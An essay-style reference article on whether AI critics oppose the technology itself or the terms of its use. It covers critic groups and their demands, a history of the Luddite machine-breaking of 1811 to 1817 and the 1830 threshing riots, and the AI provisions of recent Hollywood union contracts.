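# Opposing a Technology or Opposing Its Terms of Use: AI Critics and Their Coalitions

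## What it means to oppose a technology, or the terms on which it is used

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people who want different things. Some want a particular technology never to exist. Others would accept or even welcome it if its makers paid for the work they trained it on, asked permission first, accepted liability for damage, or went more slowly. Politicians and campaigns often combine both kinds of demand, even though someone who would be satisfied with a pause doesn't need a permanent ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) and renewed a call for a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

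Whether critics oppose a technology or only the terms on which it is used determines whether there is anything to negotiate. A film studio can bargain with an actor who wants a fee, but has nothing to offer an actor who thinks no machine should perform. The difference also affects alliances, because critics who protest together may split once one of them gets an acceptable offer. People have long confused the two kinds of opposition. "Luddite", after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, is still an insult for anyone who objects to a machine, whatever the objection.

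### Four things a critic can object to

A critic may oppose developing a technology at all. Stop AI, a civil-disobedience group, took this position in a proposal that was online in 2025. It wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. On this view, the harm begins during development, before anyone uses the system.

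Other critics object to one use of a technology, and autonomous weapons are the clearest case. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures this objection by respondents' agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. A respondent could agree with all three statements and still accept the use of the same image-recognition software in a hospital.

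Critics may also oppose the deployment terms, the conditions on which people use a technology: who decides, who gets paid, who consents, who is liable, where and how fast. Most workplace disputes are about these terms. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026), workers resist "unilateral deployment" but do not uniformly fear the tools. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by the union National Nurses United, over 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

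Finally, a critic may object to who controls the technology and profits from it. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI companies to the landowners who turned England's common fields into private property. Williams argues that most of a language model's value comes from the writing of millions of people, yet the companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars while payments to those people are in the low billions. A court ruling that training on this writing is lawful would not settle the complaint, because what is legal "may still be unjust".

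Protest slogans rarely show which of these a protester has in mind. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, start from that phrase, sprayed on a Montréal window beside a call for "social war on the smart city". They describe posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots consume. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a Montréal research institute. Luccioni and LaCroix trace the problem to the word "AI", which can refer to a technique, a model, an application, a data center or a system nobody has built. They argue that speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. Their evidence is photographs, news reports and conceptual argument. They did not survey protesters, so they establish that the slogans are ambiguous but leave open whether the protesters are confused, since someone with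 a placard about water may know exactly which data center they blame.

### What critics ask for

Critics' demands are a better guide than their slogans to whether they oppose a technology or the terms on which it is used. A prohibition bans a technology, or one use of it, outright. A conditional moratorium bans it until stated conditions are met, which suits critics whose objection depends on an unsettled question, such as whether anyone can make the system safe. Regulation allows the technology under rules, and union contracts set similar rules for a single employer or industry. Objections to power fit these categories least well, because rules restrict an owner's behavior but leave the owner in place. Critics of ownership therefore tend to ask for more, such as antitrust action or public control.

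The names critics give their demands do not reliably describe what they are asking for. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition" that could end once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. By the definitions above, that is a conditional moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who backs the statement, says in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

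### Four groups of critics

Existential-risk critics worry mainly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential, so a future in which people survive but have no control over their fate can count. These critics usually fear superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute describes as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The main organizations include that institute, Stop AI, the campaign group PauseAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older research group.

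Labor critics are unions and worker organizations concerned with jobs, pay, surveillance and control at work. In the United States they include National Nurses United, the Communications Workers of America and the two large teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the National Education Association. Some also build AI. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the National Domestic Workers Alliance has launched Ask Aya, an AI tool that coaches cleaners and carers on their rights and negotiating with employers.

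Artist critics are writers, performers, musicians and illustrators who object to the use of their work, voice or likeness, and to being replaced. The Writers Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA bargain for many of them, while the Authors Guild and the Concept Art Association are professional bodies that do not bargain collectively. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99 percent of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it. Such figures show how much artists object but little about what would change their minds.

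AI-ethics critics are researchers and campaigners concerned with present harms: discrimination, surveillance, exploited labor and concentrated corporate power. Their better-known organizations include the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Luccioni and LaCroix take this side and share its long-running complaint that talk of extinction distracts from damage already under way. They do not oppose all AI. They praise the small predictive models scientists use for climate modeling and biodiversity monitoring, and want regulators to apply existing consumer, competition and copyright law to the companies behind large models.

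The groups overlap. A screenwriter on strike is both a labor critic and an artist critic. Stop AI mainly fears human extinction, but it also wants to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to let each profession vote AI tools out to protect its jobs.

### The concession test

One way to find out what critics oppose is to ask what concession would end their objection. In an invented example, a studio wants to use AI to dub its films, copying each actor's voice into twenty languages. The software runs on a general-purpose model that the studio rents from a large AI developer. Six people sign a letter against the plan, and the studio makes five offers in turn.

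| The studio's offer | Whose objection it ends |
|---|---|
| Pay for every copied voice | A lead actor who minded only that the studio would use the voice for free |
| Consent, with a right to refuse | A second actor, who would not let the studio copy the voice unasked at any price |
| A job guarantee | A dubbing performer in Madrid who stood to lose the work |
| Outside safety testing before release | An AI-ethics researcher worried about mangled accents and stolen voice copies |
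| Cancellation | A director who believes a performance should come from a person |

The sixth signatory, an existential-risk campaigner, is still unhappy. The campaigner objected to the developer training ever stronger models, which the studio can't stop, and never minded dubbing. Cancellation also strains the alliance, because the lead actor loses a fee that had been promised by then, and two people who signed the same letter end up wanting opposite things.

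Some researchers have put similar questions to the public. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether possible AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition adviser, should be developed, and what would reverse their answer. People who found a system unacceptable were more likely to reason from rules about what is inherently wrong. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarizes a larger survey, in which Simon Friis and James Riley had 2,357 US adults rate occupations twice, once for AI as it stood and once for AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 percent of occupations, but support for automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change.

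*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports firmer opposition. In three of the four applications it covers (AI art, AI companions and legal AI), most opponents disregarded potential risks and benefits. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) relays another finding from the same project, that a majority of AI opponents said their views would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. These findings conflict less with Friis and Riley's than they seem to, because Friis and Riley asked the general public about hundreds of jobs, most of them unrelated to art or intimacy, while the moralization study looked at people already opposed. Both studies also asked about better AI. Neither shows how people would respond to a fee, a veto or a say in decisions, which is what unions and artists usually ask for. An actor who would still object to a more accurate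 voice clone might accept a contract that required the actor's consent.

The test works less well when critics have other reasons for their demands. PauseAI (2024) supports a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, partly because it would help with copyright problems and partly because it would slow progress toward superintelligence. That ban might satisfy an illustrator, but it would not satisfy PauseAI. Applying the test therefore requires knowing whether critics would stop objecting once their demands were met, which a list of demands alone does not show.

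### Where the line blurs

Terms can be so strict that they amount to a ban. PauseAI proposes to halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But it adds that the alignment problem, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, may be unsolvable, and that if it is, nobody should ever train the more powerful general systems. Stop AI thinks nobody can meet the safety condition, because no experiment can prove that a superhuman system will stay safe forever. No safety testing could therefore satisfy the group.

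That difference is about facts and forecasts more than morals. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disputes over existential risk and jobs came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, while disputes over AI companionship had much more to do with values and what counts as a real human connection. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. In principle, then, evidence could end an existential-risk critic's objection, though Yampolskiy, who likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, does not expect any to appear.

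A numerical limit can have the same effect as a condition. Stop AI says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, but it would phase out every neural network whose training took more than 10<sup>12</sup> calculations. By Stop AI's own figures, GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup>, ten trillion times as many. This limit would rule out nearly all modern neural networks.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) separates "yes or no" choices, such as whether to build a nuclear reactor, from later choices about design and arrangement, such as where a power line runs. Many technologies leave room for the later choices, but Winner argues that for some the first choice decides nearly everything, because the technology brings a particular arrangement of power with it. In the strong version of this argument, the technology cannot work without that arrangement.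 Winner's plainest case is the atom bomb, which requires a rigid chain of command for as long as it exists, whatever the country's constitution. In the weaker version, the technology is merely more compatible with one arrangement than another, as advocates of solar power say of solar panels and local democracy.

If the strong version holds for a given technology, nobody can deliver better terms for its use. An atom bomb has to be controlled through a chain of command, not by a committee, so a critic who objects to the chain of command has to object to the bomb. PauseAI comes close to this reasoning when it argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control, although it still allows for a superintelligence under strong democratic control.

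The usual reply is that people can arrange most technologies in several ways. Winner notes that defenders of workplace democracy cited assembly teams in Swedish car plants and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia as evidence that heavy industry does not need the familiar kind of boss. He leaves that dispute open and takes a "both/and" position, in which some technologies are flexible, some are not, and a single system can have parts of each kind. This seems right, and it means that anyone who claims a technology permits only one arrangement has to show it, which is easy for a bomb and much harder for dubbing software. Luccioni and LaCroix take the flexible view of AI, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that designers could build computational tools to complement workers rather than replace them.

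Winner argues, though, that freedom of choice is greatest when a technology is first introduced, before money, equipment and habit fix the arrangement in place. A critic who cares only about terms therefore has a reason to demand a halt early, while the terms can still change, and will look to outsiders like an opponent of the technology. Winner's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers and others sued the university for spending tax money on machines that benefited a few large growers, and asked the court to stop the spending. The university answered that accepting their argument would mean eliminating "all research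 with any potential practical application".

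## The Luddites of 1811 to 1817: what they broke and what they spared

Between 1811 and 1817, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. In the story, Ludd was a young knitter. His master told him to "square his needles", meaning adjust his machine, but Ludd flattened the machine with a hammer instead. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, sees the choice of such an unheroic figure as a sign that the machine-breakers could laugh at themselves.

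Modern admirers of the Luddites think that using their name as an insult misrepresents them. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion, says in NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that the Luddites hated "not the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used". If he is right, they opposed the machines' terms of use. We can check this against their actions, because they chose which machines to break, wrote letters stating their demands, and in some places stopped when those demands were met. The claim holds up well in Nottinghamshire but much less well in Yorkshire and Lancashire.

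All three regions were in economic trouble by 1811. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and two bad harvests had pushed up the price of food. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' surviving letters and songs, argues that lost markets and expensive bread hurt textile workers more than machines did, and that machines were the easiest target.

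### Nottinghamshire: good frames and bad ones

The stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine, dated from 1589 and was more than two centuries old by 1811. Framework knitters, or stockingers, earned their living on it, so abolishing the frame would have ended their trade. Most rented their frames by the week and owed the rent whether or not they had any work. Their employers were hosiers, merchants who put work out to knitters in the villages and sold the finished stockings.

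The quarrel was over how hosiers used the wide frame. Knitters made a proper stocking, called "full-fashioned", as a single shaped tube. A wide frame produced flat cloth, which workers cut into stocking shapes and sewed up the back. Knitters called these stockings "cut-ups" and thought them shoddy enough to ruin the trade's reputation. They had used wide frames for years to make pantaloons, without dispute. They objected when hosiers began using the frames for stockings, because the work took less skill and hosiers could give it to women or to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Some hosiers also paid in goods instead of money (known as "truck"), and many cut the rate per piece as the market shrank. Outsiders had also bought frames to rent out, which brought more workers into a trade that had less work.

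In early 1811, knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups. This disabled the frames without wrecking them. The hosiers would not settle, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke about fifty frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended paying "the OLD PRICES" for full-fashioned work, and the agreement seems to have held over the summer. It collapsed in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames.

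The attackers could be selective. On 10 November 1811 they went to the house of a hosier at Bulwell, probably Edward Hollingworth, who had received a letter from Ned Ludd demanding full-fashioned work and payment in money. Gunfire killed one of them. The others forced their way in and broke every wide frame, along with the furniture, but left the standard frames alone. Later that month some hosiers in the silk trade agreed to pay sixpence more a pair. The workmen published an address thanking them and listing the firms that had signed, which Randall reads as implying that those firms' frames were now safe.

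People at the time disagreed about whether the machines were new. The *Nottingham Review* wrote that knitters were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and deceptive. The *Nottingham Journal* described the targets as frames "of a new construction", and the Duke of Newcastle, the Crown's representative in the county, told the Home Office about a new machine that let manufacturers hire women in place of men. Wide frames had long been used peacefully to make pantaloons, which supports the *Review*'s account. The knitters also thought the law supported them. In January 1812, a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" cited a charter from Charles II that provided for the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods.

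Modern admirers usually describe the Luddites this way, but the description leaves some things out. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counted 151 reported incidents in the two most intense periods, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812. All but 27 were in Nottinghamshire, and only 16 of the county's 123 episodes of frame-breaking took place in Nottingham itself. In the villages, Luddites also burned haystacks and barns, robbed people at gunpoint and demanded money. Some kept breaking frames while their own side was negotiating, or broke frames indiscriminately. A woman in Mansfield who tried to protect her frames was stabbed several times and left for dead, and there were attempts to kill two Nottingham hosiers, William Trentham and Samuel Ash.

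Roberts argues that historians have inferred moderate methods from limited aims. Inferring radical aims from violent methods is just as unsafe, since a man who burned a haystack may have wanted only the old price for stockings. The indiscriminate breaking matters more, because it weakens the evidence that Luddites judged each frame by its owner's conduct. It is hard to say how common such breaking was. The records are too thin to count the frames broken in each attack, so Roberts counts episodes instead. Roberts also notes that Luddites smashed some frames because women worked them, and sees this as a defense of men's position at the head of the knitting household.

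### Yorkshire: the croppers and the shearing frame

When machine-breaking reached the woollen district around Huddersfield in February 1812, the conflict was, in Randall's words, "much more directly that of man versus machine". The men were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface, the nap, to an even height with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened their trade. The gig mill raised the nap so that it was easier to cut, and the shearing frame cut it. A stockinger could keep working a frame for better pay, but a shearing frame did the work that croppers had spent seven years learning.

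The croppers had already asked Parliament to enforce the old statutes that governed their trade. One, passed in the mid-sixteenth century under Edward VI, banned gig mills, and others regulated apprenticeship and the conduct of skilled trades. The larger manufacturers campaigned for repeal, and Parliament repealed the old regulations in 1809, after inquiries in 1803 and 1806. Some of these manufacturers then installed shearing frames in large numbers.

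One Yorkshire letter told a Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" within about a week, or Ned Ludd would send 300 men to destroy them. It named no wage or price at which he could keep them. James Brook of Honley had taken his new frame apart for fear of an attack, but the Luddites came anyway, smashed the dismantled machine and left all his other shears untouched. At a workshop in Leeds, they cut up eighteen pieces of fine cloth that machines had finished.

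By early April most of the small workshops had taken down their frames or lost them. Many of their owners had bought the machines reluctantly, to keep up with the big mills. The croppers could not stop at the small workshops, because as long as the big mills ran shearing frames, every small master would have to match their costs or lose the work. On the night of 11 April about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with soldiers and armed workers. The defenders fired around 140 rounds in twenty minutes, according to Richard Jones's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* in History Today. Two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month four men ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, and after that the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

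Here the machine itself was the target. The croppers did not hate machinery in general, and a guarantee of equally good work might have satisfied them, but Randall records no manufacturer who offered one. The settlement they had sought from Parliament to protect their livelihoods was a prohibition, although a narrow one, because it would have kept a machine out of use by law.

### Lancashire and Cheshire: steam looms and bread

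Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it took until around 1811 for improved versions to make weaving coarse cotton cloth by steam profitable. Larger manufacturers began to build weaving factories, which threatened the livelihoods of handloom weavers, who worked at home. The weavers first tried to negotiate agreements with manufacturers to restrain the use of the looms, so some of them would presumably have accepted less than a ban at that stage. The talks failed, and in March 1812 an informer reported that the weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms".

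The following month Thomas Garside, a manufacturer in Stockport, got a letter signed "General Justice" threatening to burn down his factory unless he removed his dressing machines, which prepared thread for power looms, within seven days. The writer had considered burning it already but held back because other "Industrious Masters" occupied parts of the building. That restraint was as careful as anything from Nottingham, but the writer also promised to destroy the machines and the steam looms "Let Who Will be the Owners". In Nottingham, whether a machine was broken had depended on who owned it.

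The attacks were bigger than elsewhere and often took place in daylight. On 14 April a crowd of over 3,000 broke windows at several mills in Stockport, then destroyed the looms at a mill in Edgley. Two men dressed as women, calling themselves "General Ludd's wives", led groups around the district demanding food and money. At Middleton on 20 April the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill shot five people dead, and a crowd returned the next day and destroyed Burton's house. The firm then announced it would stop using its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 steam looms inside.

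These crowds' aims are harder to work out than the croppers', because food riots and political protests took place in the same weeks. A demonstration in Manchester against the government turned into a riot, and some rioters went on to attack a mill. Spinners, colliers and carters marched to Macclesfield and seized food. Someone who threw a stone through a factory window that month might have been angry about looms, the price of bread or the Prince Regent. The organized attacks still targeted the looms, and Randall notes that manufacturers made no general concession on their use.

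### Petitions, soldiers and trials

When most of the Nottingham hosiers voluntarily agreed to pay more, those who refused could undercut them, which put pressure on the rest to abandon the agreement. The framework knitters therefore wanted Parliament to regulate the trade. Parliament had already refused them once, in 1778, and knitters had responded by throwing machines into the streets.

The government first acted against the frame-breaking, introducing a bill in February 1812 to make it punishable by death. The bill became law by early March. The existing penalty was up to fourteen years' transportation, or exile to a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords, asking whether there was not "blood enough in your penal code". George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk and an opponent of the Luddites, warned that it would backfire, because his informants had told him they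 would not help to send anyone to the gallows. The new law frightened people but did little to help prosecutors. At the Nottingham assizes in March, judges had to apply the older law to crimes that predated the new one. They transported five men by Randall's count, or seven by Jones's and Roberts's.

As the frame-breaking subsided, a committee led by Gravener Henson, a framework knitter, petitioned for a law against "frauds and abuses" in the trade. More than 10,000 people signed within days. Henson was hopeful and wrote home that the knitters had only "Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning followers of the free-market economist Adam Smith. But those followers prevailed. Parliament first stripped the bill of most of its content, and the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, by then Home Secretary, hoped that nobody would bring a bill on such a principle before the House again.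 Parliament was rejecting a set of terms, since the bill was meant to regulate the trade and did not propose to abolish any machine.

Soldiers had meanwhile moved into all three regions. General Maitland commanded about 7,000 troops around Manchester, and there were nearly 6,000 more in the Midlands and Yorkshire. One historian estimates a total of 35,000, including the local militia. Magistrates ran networks of spies and had suspects arrested at night, and Randall thinks some interrogators probably used torture. A special court in Lancashire passed eight death sentences in May 1812, mostly for food rioting and arson. In January 1813, another special court at York convicted George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith of Horsfall's murder after the jury deliberated for twenty minutes. The three were hanged 36 hours later. Eight days later, the authorities hanged fourteen more people, some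 for the attack on Rawfolds and others for crimes with little connection to Luddism.

Scattered attacks continued in the Midlands after that. In June 1816 James Towle led a group of Nottinghamshire men in a raid on a lace mill at Loughborough, and seven men were eventually hanged for it. The frame-breaking was over by 1817.

### Who took the Luddites' side

The Luddites' most useful allies were neighbors who would not inform on them. Nottingham's town council collected about £2,000 for rewards and learned almost nothing. Coldham complained that it was hard to find anyone in the knitting trade "who is not heart and soul embarked in it". In Yorkshire, many of the men who attacked Rawfolds went home with gunshot wounds, but nobody would identify them. Some men from other trades also fought. Neither of the two men who died at Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade, and the dead of Middleton included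 miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

Richer sympathizers tended to support only part of the Luddites' case. Byron objected to hanging people for breaking frames, which did not amount to supporting the knitters' demand for full-fashioned stockings. J. T. Becher, a clergyman in Nottinghamshire, blamed hosiers who had failed to pay the agreed rates, and proposed that Parliament fix frame rents. But Roberts quotes Becher accusing the knitters of too much politics, poaching and time in the alehouse. Even *The Times*, which wanted the disorder put down, urged the manufacturers to consider the workmen's real demands.

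The Luddites lost some of this goodwill when they turned to killing. The *Leeds Mercury*, which its Tory rival accused of encouraging them, called the attempts to murder employers "foreign to the feeling of Englishmen". The attempt on Trentham's life in Nottingham in April 1812 made it harder for Henson's committee, then lobbying in London, to persuade politicians.

The knitters also disagreed among themselves. By Roberts's count, 2,629 people signed Henson's petition in the town of Nottingham and only 2,078 in the rest of the county, where most of the frames were. If Randall's total of more than 10,000 is also right, over half of the signatures came from outside Nottinghamshire. A delegate from the village of Basford complained that the men sent to London worked in lace and plain silk, the better-paid branches, and were neglecting the makers of plain stockings. Roberts concludes that the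 villages where most of the frame-breaking happened were not much attached to the parliamentary campaign. Randall objects to separating the petitioners from the frame-breakers, since the same communities had protected the frame-breakers for months and then signed in large numbers. The petition figures support Roberts on the villages' level of enthusiasm. They are little evidence of whether frame-breakers would have rejected Henson's bill if it had passed, and it is difficult to see why they would have.

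### What historians have made of it

Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers in scattered workshops could not easily organize a strike, but they could destroy an employer's property until he agreed to talk. Breaking a frame also stopped other knitters from working it for lower pay, so it served partly as a picket line. Hobsbawm found that workers showed no special hostility to new machines that left them no worse off. His phrase fits Nottinghamshire, where a bargain was possible, but it fits Rawfolds poorly because Cartwright meant to mechanize as far as he could and the croppers wanted his machines gone.

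For centuries English law had regulated wages, apprenticeship and the quality of goods, at least on paper. E. P. Thompson argued that Luddism came at the "crisis-point" when Parliament replaced this system with free markets against the will of working people. He also saw Luddism as a movement that "continually trembled on the edge" of revolution. Malcolm Thomis disagreed and argued that the Luddites broke machines as a calculated policy and had no wider political aim. Later work by J. R. Dinwiddy suggests that each was right about a different region, because industrial and political protest became entangled in the northern counties but apparently not in the East Midlands.

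Randall follows Thompson on the law, arguing that the Luddites were defending customary ways of working that they believed the constitution protected. Randall also argues that the risings destroyed an older pattern in which riots opened negotiations. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812*, also treats custom as central and warns against seeing Luddism as a step toward modern trade unions.

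Jones is less sympathetic, arguing in History Today that the Luddites' chief motive was to protect their "relatively privileged" status at everyone else's expense, and that the new machines freed workers for other industries and made cloth cheaper. According to a University of Cambridge summary of his research, the movement never had more than a couple of thousand members, in an industry that employed a million people. Jones worked mainly on Yorkshire, where the croppers had been a powerful craft, and his description fits other places badly. About two-thirds of Nottinghamshire's knitters worked in the coarser branches of the trade, where Roberts puts the average wage at around seven shillings a week when a large loaf cost more than a shilling. The crowd at Stockport alone was bigger than Jones's figure for the whole movement, though most of the people in it may not count as Luddites.

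None of these historians thinks the Luddites were against technology in general. Binfield argues this most directly, pointing out that the violence ended even though the machines remained. Binfield attributes its end to the government lifting trade restrictions, food prices falling, employers making some concessions on wages and machinery, and soldiers and spies suppressing the riots, and reasons that the first three would not have helped if machinery had been the main grievance. But suppression, including hangings, can end a protest whatever its cause, and in Yorkshire fortified buildings stopped the attacks on large mills well before falling prices could have had much effect. What the Luddites broke and spared is better evidence of what they wanted than when they stopped.

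### A check from the threshing machines of 1830

The Luddites left records too patchy for statistics to help much, but a later wave of machine-breaking offers a way to test how much the machine mattered. In 1830 farm workers across England rioted in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing, and one of their main targets was the threshing machine. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income when done by hand. Navickas found a diary by Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, recording that in April 1812 neighbors had already taken down their threshing machines for fear of the Luddites. That May, someone burned a barn a few miles away that had a threshing machine inside.

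Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether places with more threshing machines had more riots in 1830 to 1832. They searched advertisements in 60 regional newspapers for farms with a threshing machine and for manufacturers' lists of customers, added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, and matched the results to records of more than 3,000 riots, which gave them data on 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes that had one. After allowing for population, the share of people working in agriculture, distance from the first riot and other differences, they found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

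This correlation could mislead. For example, farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore estimated the effect using differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil type affected how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. Since neither farmers nor rioters had chosen the soil, the differences in machine numbers due to soil should not depend on their expectations or fears. By this estimate, each machine caused more than six extra riots.

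That number is too large to take literally. Newspapers advertised only some of the machines in use, so each recorded machine probably represents several. The method is also valid only if clay affected rioting solely through machines, but heavy land may have differed in other ways that the controls miss. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size because the simple comparison and the soil method give the same direction.

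The threshing machine's effect on rioting was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, turning shared fields and pasture into private farms and leaving laborers with nothing but wages. Parishes close to manufacturing towns had fewer riots, which Caprettini and Voth attribute to workers being able to leave for other jobs. In an American Economic Association summary, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, where someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. The machines did cause unrest, but how much depended on what else laborers had to live on. This supports the view that people were defending a livelihood, though it cannot show what terms they would have accepted from a farmer who wanted to keep the machine.

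### The name in 2025 and 2026

Both sides of the argument over AI now use the word "Luddite". David Friedberg, a tech investor and White House adviser, said on a podcast that the claim that AI will destroy jobs is "a Luddite idea" and that events disprove it every day. Others have adopted the word with pride. Stening (2026), in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, reports that *The Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", and mentions a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club. NPR describes similar clubs at colleges, whose members give up their smartphones, and a series of events in New York called "The Summer of Ludd".

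Critics of AI mostly use the name "Luddite" to make an argument about power. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, presents AI at work as the latest round of an old struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage over workers. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* asks who decides what AI is for, "who benefits, and who pays the price". A newsletter from NEPC (2026), an education policy center at the University of Colorado, quotes three researchers who say the Luddites rejected "not machines themselves" but their use to de-skill labor and concentrate power. The researchers see a parallel with AI tools in schools. Nichols's *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, in *The Nation*, connects the name to Senator Sanders's call in December 2025 for a moratorium on building data centers.

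This use of the Luddites fits Nottinghamshire, where knitters worked at frames every day and spared the employers who paid properly. It is wrong as a description of all Luddites. Croppers wanted shearing frames gone, and by the spring of 1812 weavers wanted steam looms gone too, whoever owned them. NPR's summary obscures this difference by placing power looms in Nottingham. Nichols may have more historical support than Merchant in one respect, because a demand to stop building has a precedent among the northern Luddites.

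Friedberg's use is no better. The croppers and handloom weavers were right that machines would take their work, even if Jones is also right that the wider economy gained. Caprettini and Voth found winter unemployment of 7.6 percent where threshing machines had spread, compared with 5.5 percent elsewhere.

Binfield would rather nobody used "Luddite" as a modern insult or badge, and thinks doing so shows "ignorance of the particularity of historical conditions". This seems too strict for people who borrow an argument about wages and control, since some Luddites did make that argument. But they would also have to accept the rest of the Luddites' record, including the hostility to untrained workers and the smashing of frames of women who had taken a knitting job. Students who give up their phones have a weaker claim to the name, because a Nottingham stockinger worked at a machine all day and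 wanted to keep doing so at the old rates of pay.

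## Union contracts in Hollywood and at the ports

The Nottingham knitters' deal with the hosiers collapsed because firms that refused to sign could undercut those that signed. Some modern unions avoid this problem by bargaining with associations of employers. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA each bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), and the resulting contracts bind all the major studios and streaming services. Dockworkers bargain with one association on the Pacific coast and another on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts.

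The Hollywood unions and the West Coast dockworkers bargained over the terms on which employers could use the technology. The East Coast dockworkers demanded that employers keep automation out. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, mostly went to lawmakers instead, asking them to require a human in every heavy autonomous truck.

### Writers: what counts as a script

Both Hollywood unions went on strike in 2023, and the writers' first demands on AI came close to a prohibition. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and similar work. It also wanted to bar AI text as source material and to stop anyone training AI on its members' scripts. Under the new Article 72 of the agreement that the WGA (2023) reached that September, studios may still generate scripts with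 AI, but they save very little on writers' pay by doing so.

In the article's opening definition, the two sides agreed that AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer", so nothing it produces is literary material. Without this definition, a studio could generate a poor first draft, hire a person to fix it and pay only for a rewrite, which earns a writer less than a new script and may mean sharing the credit.

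In one example from the contract, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must disclose that the screenplay came from AI. It must also pay Writer A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. If the studio later hires Writer B to rework Writer A's version, Writer B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and Writer A's script counts when the guild decides the credits. Writer A can also qualify for "separated rights", such as sequel payments, which belong to the creators of original stories.

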